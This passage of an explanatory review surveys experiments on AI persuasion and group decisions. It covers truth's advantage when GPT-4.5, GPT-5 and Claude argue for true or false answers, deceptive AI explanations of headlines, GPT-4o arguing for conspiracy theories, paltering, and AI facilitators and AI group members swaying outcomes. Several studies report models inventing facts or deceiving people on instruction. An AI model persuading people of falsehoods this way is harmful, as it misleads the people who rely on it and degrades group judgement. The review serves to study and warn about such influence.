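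The truth's advantage was about one percentage point among people who were 50% sure of their answer and 17 points among people who were 90% sure. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the persuader's predicted success fell from 82% to 60% among people who had the right answer, but only from 83% to 77% among people who had the wrong one. This is probably because people who are confident and right often know something that conflicts with a false argument, while people who are confident and wrong have little to use against a true one. This explanation also fits the Linda puzzle, where people who were very sure of the wrong answer changed their minds as readily as anyone else.

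The advantage also depended on conversation. During the first four rounds of the third experiment, among people who got no feedback, GPT-4.5 succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. When the adviser merely stated an answer, the figures were 25% and 32%. True answers had no advantage when merely stated, so something in the exchange must have exposed the false ones.

GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded that the answer it was arguing for was wrong. One question asked when a jar of sourdough starter is half full if the starter doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of the conversations that required it to argue for day 5. That position was hard to defend because anyone can show that a jar half full on day 5 would be full on day 6. This question accounted for almost half of all the AI's concessions. Without the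 conversations that ended in a concession, the overall truth advantage falls from ten points to eight and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.053). But excluding them probably understates the advantage, because one way the truth might win is that a persuader can't keep defending a false position.

Even so, if the advantage requires confidence, it applies to few of these answers. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those were wrong, so about 12% of all answers were both confident and right. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find difficult, so the share may be higher in everyday life. But people also tend to consult an AI about things they don't know, which may lower it.

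### Human and AI persuaders

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone got feedback. People were about 90% sure of their answers at the start. In the last conversation, persuaders succeeded this often:

| Persuader | Arguing for the true answer | Arguing for the false answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
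| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |

GPT-5 was more persuasive than people when arguing for both true and false answers, and its lead was larger for false ones. The truth advantage was about twice as large for human persuaders as for GPT-5, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a quiz that paid people for correct answers. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong, compared with 85.1% and 35.4% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 points with true answers and 10.3 with false ones, although success rates near 90% leave less room for a lead.

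Claude's two figures include people who would have chosen the right answer anyway, so the large gap between them may not mean that its true arguments were more persuasive. Its true arguments raised quiz takers' accuracy to 88.6%, and its false ones lowered it to 54.3%. The two effects are equal if people would have scored about 71% alone, midway between the two figures. If they would have scored lower than that, the true arguments had more effect, and if they would have scored higher, the false ones did.

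People may be worse at arguing for falsehoods partly because they find it hard to lie. In the last conversations of Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, human persuaders assigned to argue for a false answer succeeded 43% of the time if they had originally given that answer, compared with 26% if they had given the right one.

Language models might have a similar weakness. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested models on subjective questions and found them more persuasive when they defended the side they already favoured. The paper presents this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But subjective questions have no true side, so the result shows only that models argue better for what they favour. If GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 already favoured the right answers to the 30 questions, this effect could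 explain some or all of the AI's truth advantage. The effect would then offer no protection against a model that favoured a false answer.

### Why wrong arguments worked so often

In the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, nobody with the right answer gave it up after reading another student's wrong argument. Four differences could explain why so many people did so here:

- A persuader in a conversation can answer objections, which a printed argument can't.
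- Language models are more skilled at arguing than students are.
- The students' arguments were honest mistakes, while the AI could invent facts. It made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer.
- Many participants were unsure of their answers, and with only two options, people often pick the right one by luck.

No experiment has varied all four, but each has some evidence behind it. Uncertainty matters a great deal, but it can't be the whole explanation. When people got no feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong won over 89% of those who were unsure and 48% of those who were sure. People can also be sure of an answer without understanding why it is right. Someone who has solved the Linda puzzle can go through the two cases again, but someone who correctly says that all the planets would fit between the Earth and the Moon may only remember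 reading it somewhere. If an adviser then gives plausible diameters whose total is too large, that person has no way to check them.

Skill is also only part of the explanation. Ordinary participants who argued for false answers still succeeded 33% of the time with people who were about 90% sure of the right one, so GPT-5's greater skill can explain at most the rise from 33% to 63%.

### A single false explanation

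False arguments can persuade people without any conversation. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system, about half of which was wrong, and could change their answer. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's.

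*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the size of the effects. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who scored well on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test were not reliably better protected.

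Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people's ratings moved further after reading the deceptive ones. That comparison is biased if people start closer to the truth than to the falsehood. Someone who rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 can move only one point towards the truth, but three points away from it.

MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that false explanations had less effect on belief in false headlines when they didn't logically support the verdict, and therefore recommends teaching people logical thinking. This would help with some false explanations, but not with those whose conclusions follow from invented facts. For example, an AI might argue that two firms plan to merge because they have announced a merger. A reader who checks only the logic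 will find nothing wrong, even if neither firm has announced anything.

### Skilled debaters and the number of claims

The strongest test of AI against skilled people concerns political opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss one of ten British policy proposals by text with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while AI systems moved it by about 14.

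After practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, the debaters did only slightly better, at 9.7 points. The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters had, at around 50 words every minute and a half. This cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%.

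These policy questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't measure a truth advantage. But false claims put a persuader at a disadvantage only if listeners notice them, and here they mostly didn't. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

Persuaders don't always need to make many claims, though. In the 30-question experiments, GPT-4.5 was limited to 300 characters per message, and conversations in the first experiment lasted just over a minute on average. A persuader may need many facts to shift a political opinion but only one or two to change someone's answer to a question about a canoe.

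### Conspiracy theories and a rule against false claims

If false arguments persuade people because they contain invented facts, an AI limited to accurate claims should be much worse at misleading people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory.

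| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about equally persuasive when arguing for a theory and against it. The 30-question experiments would lead us to expect this, since these people had no firm belief to defend. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The truth still had a slight advantage among the largest changes in belief. With the safeguards removed, arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 8% for arguments in favour. But people rated the arguments in favour as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI grew more after hearing them.

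The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for conspiracies by more than half and left the effect of arguing against them almost unchanged. It worked partly by making the model change sides. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to support the theory, it didn't really do so, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. For the overall average to be +4.8, belief must have risen by about 8 points in the rest:

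(4.8 + 0.15 × 14.4) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 8.2

When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was therefore about two thirds of the standard version's. Costello and colleagues describe this as a 67% reduction, but their averages fit better with 67% of the effect remaining. By this calculation, nearly half of the instruction's benefit came from the model failing to argue for the theory as it was told to.

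An accurate persuader can still mislead by choosing which facts to mention and leaving out their context, which researchers call paltering. Checking each claim won't expose this, because each one is true. The problem resembles a hidden profile, except that the speaker withholds the decisive facts on purpose. Anyone who wants to spread a falsehood can also omit the instruction to be accurate, so that instruction is mainly useful to companies that want to keep their own models from misleading people.

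People could be talked out of their new beliefs. After the first experiment, participants who had heard an AI argue for a conspiracy learnt that it had misled them, and a second AI corrected its false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Discussion might do the same, but a colleague in a meeting would usually have no record of what the AI had said, and would usually be speaking to people who had not been told that it was deceiving them.

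### What members would bring to a discussion

The experiments give a rough idea of how many right answers would survive until a group met. Suppose three people have each chosen the right answer, and an AI then argues against it with each of them separately. If each has the same chance of giving it up, independently of the others, the results are:

| Chance that each person gives up the right answer | At least one of three keeps it | At least two of three keep it |
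|---|---|---|
| 48% (very sure, no feedback, adviser always wrong before) | 89% | 53% |
| 63% (fairly sure, GPT-5 in the fourth experiment) | 75% | 31% |
| 71% (unsure, adviser right half the time before) | 64% | 20% |
| 96% (unsure, adviser always right before) | 12% | 0.5% |

In the first three rows, most groups would still include someone with the right answer, which is enough if truth wins. If the majority wins, nearly half of groups would get the answer wrong in the first row, and most would in every other row. Members of real groups would probably be right or wrong together more often than this, because they face the same question and similar arguments. An argument that fools one of them is likely to fool the others.

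A group member who keeps the right answer must also be able to defend it, which someone who kept it only out of stubbornness can't do. In the first three of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant to persuasion, but people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not. So the member with the best credentials may be no more likely than anyone else to come to the discussion still holding the right answer.

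## Groups that receive misleading AI advice

An AI that misleads the members of a group one at a time may still leave somebody with the right answer. Whether that person can save the group depends on how the group decides, as the following illustration shows. Suppose five people start with the right answer, an AI argues for a false one with each of them separately, and the five then meet without it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 29% of people kept the right answer when they had been unsure of it and the adviser had been right half the time. When they had been very sure of it and got no feedback about an adviser that was always wrong, 52% kept it. If each member keeps the right answer at one of these rates, independently of the others, the group's chances of recovering it are:

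| How the group decides | 29% keep the right answer | 52% keep the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth wins (one right member is enough) | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Truth-supported wins (it takes two) | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Majority wins (it takes three) | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| No discussion (one person alone) | 0.29 | 0.52 |

Discussion would undo most of the harm under a truth-wins rule, even if only 29% of members keep the right answer. Under a majority-wins rule, it would add to the harm, because a group of five would be right only about half as often as a single member.

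These figures depend heavily on the members responding independently. If the same argument instead convinces either all five members or none, all five have the right answer in 29% of groups and none do in the other 71%. The group is then right 29% of the time whichever rule it follows, so discussion brings no gain. If members all respond alike in half of the groups and independently in the rest, the probability that a group is right under the "truth wins" rule is about 0.55 instead of 0.82.

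A member may also have the right answer without being able to prove it. The 29% figure comes from people who had been close to guessing between two options, so many were right by luck. If only half of those who keep the right answer can prove it, the chance that a group of five contains such a person falls from 82% to 54%. And a member who can prove it will face stronger opposition than usual, because the others can repeat what the AI told them. But groups sometimes work out an answer that no member had, which the calculation leaves out.

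Each experiment on groups with AI advice lacks some part of this set-up. In some, the AI gives a verdict without arguing for it, or is right more often than wrong. In others, the AI joins the discussion, or the question has no right answer.

### Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked 326 online workers to predict whether defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race, charge and earlier offences, and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several American states have used. Everyone first judged eight practice cases and learnt how they and COMPAS had done. COMPAS was right on five. Then 93 people judged six more cases alone, while 92 groups of two or three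 discussed theirs by text chat and had to agree on a prediction.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the algorithm when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the algorithm more often whether it was right or wrong, and the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). The two effects nearly cancel because the algorithm was only slightly better than a coin toss. It was right on 57% of the profiles from which the researchers drew the cases, so the expected effect of the groups' extra reliance is roughly

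0.57 × 13 − 0.43 × 15 ≈ 1 percentage point

The same extra reliance would have made groups about 10 points more accurate than individuals if the algorithm had been right 90% of the time, and 15 points less accurate if an AI had always argued for the wrong answer. So the similar accuracy of groups and individuals in this experiment doesn't show that groups would do as well as individuals against AI persuaders.

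Majority rule explains very little of why groups followed the algorithm more than individuals did. If three people each have a 53% chance of following wrong advice, a majority of them will do so 54% of the time. A better explanation, suggested by the chat logs, is that the algorithm served as a tiebreaker. One member wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Others used its prediction to support their own opinion or to open the discussion.

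A tiebreaker would matter most in pairs, and 43 of the 92 groups were pairs because a third member had dropped out or been inactive. Suppose trios followed their majority, and pairs rejected the algorithm's prediction only if both members did. Starting from the individual rates, pairs would follow wrong advice 78% of the time and trios 54%, for an average of 65% across the actual mix of groups, close to the observed 68%. Under the same rule, groups would follow correct advice 77% of the time, close to the observed 76%. This is only a reconstruction, and comparing the pairs with the trios would test it. But it shows that groups can become much more dependent on an algorithm without any member trusting it more, if they use its prediction to settle disagreements.

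Some groups did discuss whether the algorithm deserved their trust, and one member pointed out that it had been wrong on many of the practice cases. When groups correctly rejected its advice, they were more confident than individuals who did so (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Groups were about equally accurate for Black and White defendants (57% and 59%), whereas individuals' accuracy was 48% for Black defendants and roughly 62% for White ones. Groups whose members had weighed race and the seriousness of the charge differently in an earlier session relied less on the algorithm, but their predictions were no more accurate, since relying less on a mediocre algorithm doesn't help people who have nothing better to use.

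The comparison is flawed because 22 of the 93 individuals had been assigned to groups that never formed. These 22 may have differed from people who were prompt enough to join a group, although the two samples performed alike on the practice cases.

A larger limitation here is that COMPAS gave verdicts without arguments. Jones and colleagues found that a false answer persuaded more people when the AI argued for it than when it merely stated it, so a persuader might have misled these groups even more often. But a group can also examine an argument, and on a logic puzzle, one member may notice that the AI's explanation doesn't work. A verdict of "will reoffend" contains no reasoning to check, and no member can prove it wrong, because predicting a crime is a judgmental task.

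### Conferring before or after seeing the advice

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave Italian master's students puzzles such as finding which pair of numbers didn't belong in a list. The students first answered alone, then saw an answer and an explanation on a screen that imitated a chatbot. The researchers had written all 19 replies beforehand, 13 of them right and 6 wrong. The first nine were correct, to build trust.

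Twenty-two students worked alone with this advice, and the rest worked in teams of four. Some teams saw the advice first and then had two minutes to discuss it. Others talked for a minute, agreed on an answer, and had one more minute after seeing the advice.

| | Members' first answers | After conferring without AI | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with AI | – | – | 69% |
| Teams that saw the advice first | 58% | – | 79% |
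| Teams that conferred first | 50% | 58% | 75% |

A student who always copied the simulated AI would have scored 68%. Individuals did about as well, and both kinds of team did somewhat better, though these differences could be due to chance. Students in teams were also less likely than individuals to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, the opposite of what happened with COMPAS. Demonstrability could explain the contrast, because a team can check an explanation of a number puzzle, but so could other differences between the experiments. Natali's students met in person, and each had committed to an answer before seeing the advice.

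Natali and colleagues conclude that talking with peers improves performance more than anything else, but their own error counts suggest that AI advice helped more. In the teams that conferred before seeing the AI's advice, the members' combined answers initially contained 38 errors. A minute of conferring removed six of them, and another minute with the AI's advice removed 13 more.

These teams also relied less on the AI. They were less likely to abandon a right answer because of wrong advice, and more likely to keep a wrong answer despite right advice. Natali and colleagues suggest that conferring first leads to groupthink, in which members settle on a shared view and stop questioning it. The shorter time with the advice would explain the result equally well. In either case, the better order depends on how accurate the AI is. A team that holds on to its first answer loses more than it gains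 if the AI is right two times in three, but it should hold on if the AI argues only for falsehoods.

These results come from very few teams. Natali and colleagues report six, but their error counts imply seven, of which three saw the AI's advice first and four discussed first. One unusually good or stubborn team could have produced most of the difference between the two orders.

People can also seek a second opinion from another AI. In Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), *More Isn't Always Better*, individuals received advice from panels of AIs on three kinds of task. Small panels made them more accurate than a single AI did, but larger panels did not improve accuracy further. When the AIs mostly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. One dissenter in a human group may also reduce this pressure by showing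 the others that they can reject the advice. AIs that share training data or read the same false source will often be wrong about the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Reflecting with an AI before the discussion

An AI can also prepare people for a discussion without giving them answers. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The groups discussed a policy question, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

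Li and colleagues then scored every message on seven qualities, including how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Writing alone brought no detectable improvement and left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did, as the argumentative theory would predict.

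The benefit appeared only in the 303 groups whose members disagreed beforehand. In the 88 groups that leaned one way, all three kinds of preparation gave similar results. Reflection may therefore help least when a persuader has misled every member, because nobody is left to disagree.

Li and colleagues also could not measure whether better-scored discussions were more accurate, because the policies had no correct answer. Google's language model Gemma 4 both guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so discussions may have scored higher for adopting the style its questions encouraged. Checks against another model and against human ratings of 108 messages reduce this concern.

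The chatbot did not seem to push people towards a conclusion. During the seven minutes, 30% of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. But after the discussion, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far and in the same directions. This result depends on the chatbot having been instructed to stay neutral. A persuader with the same seven minutes would talk privately with every member just before the meeting, as in the illustration with five people.

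### A facilitator that shifts the outcome

Even an AI that only manages the conversation can affect what a group decides. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three helped divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members individually split a budget among three charities, before and after a five-minute text discussion. Groups whose members agreed more closely had more say over the real money.

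The larger of the two experiments had 225 groups. Each went through one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised what people had said, and one with an AI that stepped in when it detected a problem, such as agreement without reasons. Neither facilitator reliably increased agreement, which had little room to grow because it was typically around 91 out of 100 after the first round.

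The facilitators did change where some of the money went. Compared with rounds without a facilitator, members gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less in rounds with the AI that stepped in and 3.8 points less in rounds with the AI that summarised. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators often repeated a split that one member had proposed, which turned an unusual suggestion into a starting point for everyone. The summarising AI also wrote more than the three members combined, at about 186 words per discussion against their 128.

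Parisi and colleagues had not planned to test individual charities, and nine charities with two facilitators made 18 comparisons. At least one of 18 comparisons will fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance about 60% of the time. But the shifts for the Global Fund for Women had p-values below 0.001, which would be rare even among 18. The shifts show influence but not error, because there was no correct way to divide the money.

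Participants weren't wary of the facilitators. Most preferred having one, and they reported more trust in the process in the same conditions in which the allocations shifted in a direction nobody had asked for. Participants' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a facilitator hasn't influenced a group's decision. Many also said that the AI had made the discussion more inclusive, but members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than without it, and people wrote slightly fewer messages. The AI facilitator in the city-choosing experiment by Alsobay and colleagues did get more members to share facts, but their groups' choices were as poor as those made without it.

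### An AI as a member of the group

People often can't tell that a member of their group is an AI. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into three-member text chats without telling them that one or both of the other members could be AIs. Afterwards, participants correctly identified 31% of the AIs but also labelled 28% of the humans as AIs, so they could barely tell the two apart.

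The AIs were instructed either to be supportive, by encouraging others and seeking consensus, or to be contrarian, by challenging others and dissenting. Adding one contrarian AI to two people lowered their psychological safety (the sense that one can speak up without being embarrassed or punished) by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with all-human groups. It also lowered the rated quality of the discussion. Adding one supportive AI raised discussion quality and left psychological safety about the same.

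Individual performance followed a different pattern on a task in which participants imagined that they had crashed in a freezing wilderness and ranked the salvaged items by how much they would help them survive. The rankings were scored against an expert ranking. People who had discussed the task with another person and a contrarian AI later improved on their own first rankings by nearly 0.9 standard deviations more than people from all-human groups did. A less pleasant discussion can evidently teach people more, so the highly rated discussions in Li's experiment were not necessarily more accurate.

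People who worked with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human groups, so disagreement may not explain the gains, although variety also predicted improvement on the selection task. The AIs may have helped in both cases because they knew more about the task. The exercise has circulated since at least 1987, and the expert ranking may well have been in the models' training data. The contrarian AIs were also not told to defend a falsehood. A dissenter that argues for a wrong answer might be just as unpleasant and teach people the wrong thing.

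If a group votes, an AI member adds a vote as well as arguments. Suppose three people each have a 48% chance of giving in to a false argument. If only they vote, the majority will be wrong 47% of the time. If two copies of the AI arguing for the false claim also vote, they need to convince only one person to win a majority of the five votes, and the chance of a wrong majority rises to 86%.

Copies of one model do tend to act together, according to Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. Participants and AI agents repeatedly described the same abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, the experiment paired them at random, and each partner saw the other's description afterwards. Chen and colleagues measured how similar the descriptions had become by the last round:

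| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | 4% higher |

When a group had only a few agents, they adapted to the humans and helped them agree. When a third or half of the members were agents, neither side fully adapted, and the group converged less. When three quarters were agents, the group agreed again, but on the agents' kind of description. Groups with few agents described the shape as something like a sitting rabbit, while groups of mostly agents spoke of triangles and squares. Both kinds of group scored about the same on agreement, even though the humans' way of seeing the shape had disappeared from the latter.

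The agents had an advantage from the start because their first descriptions were much more alike than the humans'. They also changed their descriptions less over the rounds. When Chen and colleagues instructed the agents to be more persistent, the group agreed less, but the agents had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions. A smaller model had much less influence, so the exact shares of agents at which groups change course probably depend on the model. No description of the shape was false, and people had little reason to defend their own. Someone who can prove an answer should be harder to draw into an AI-led consensus, but this experiment did not test that.

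Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Lie*, found that a deceptive AI assistant can harm a three-person team's performance on trivia questions. Members who notice that an assistant is often wrong may still not suspect deception. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who had repeatedly learnt that their adviser was wrong thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). A group might respond very differently to these two explanations, since an assistant that makes honest mistakes is still worth consulting.

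### False claims in groups of language models

Researchers have also introduced false claims into discussions among language models alone. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, had three copies of a model debate a question after some of them had read a false passage. When one copy had read it, the debate did no better than a majority vote among three copies that never interacted. When two or three had, the debate beat the vote in most cases, by up to 24 percentage points, much as chat helped human groups most on statements that the majority got wrong. In Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), *When Truth Is Distributed*, five copies of a model each knew part of a story about an object that moved from place to place. A majority of the other copies worked out its final location in 72.5% of runs when all five were honest, and in 14.2% when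 a copy that knew about the last move gave false testimony. The false claim kept spreading among the honest copies even after the deceptive one had left. These results are weak evidence about people. Copies of one model share the same knowledge and blind spots, so they offer less of the variety that helps human groups. They are also unusually sensitive to the wording of their instructions. In the first study, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when the copies voted. Models also have no reputation to protect or colleagues to please, whereas a person may doubt the AI's claim but stay silent, or may remember something from outside the experiment that refutes it.
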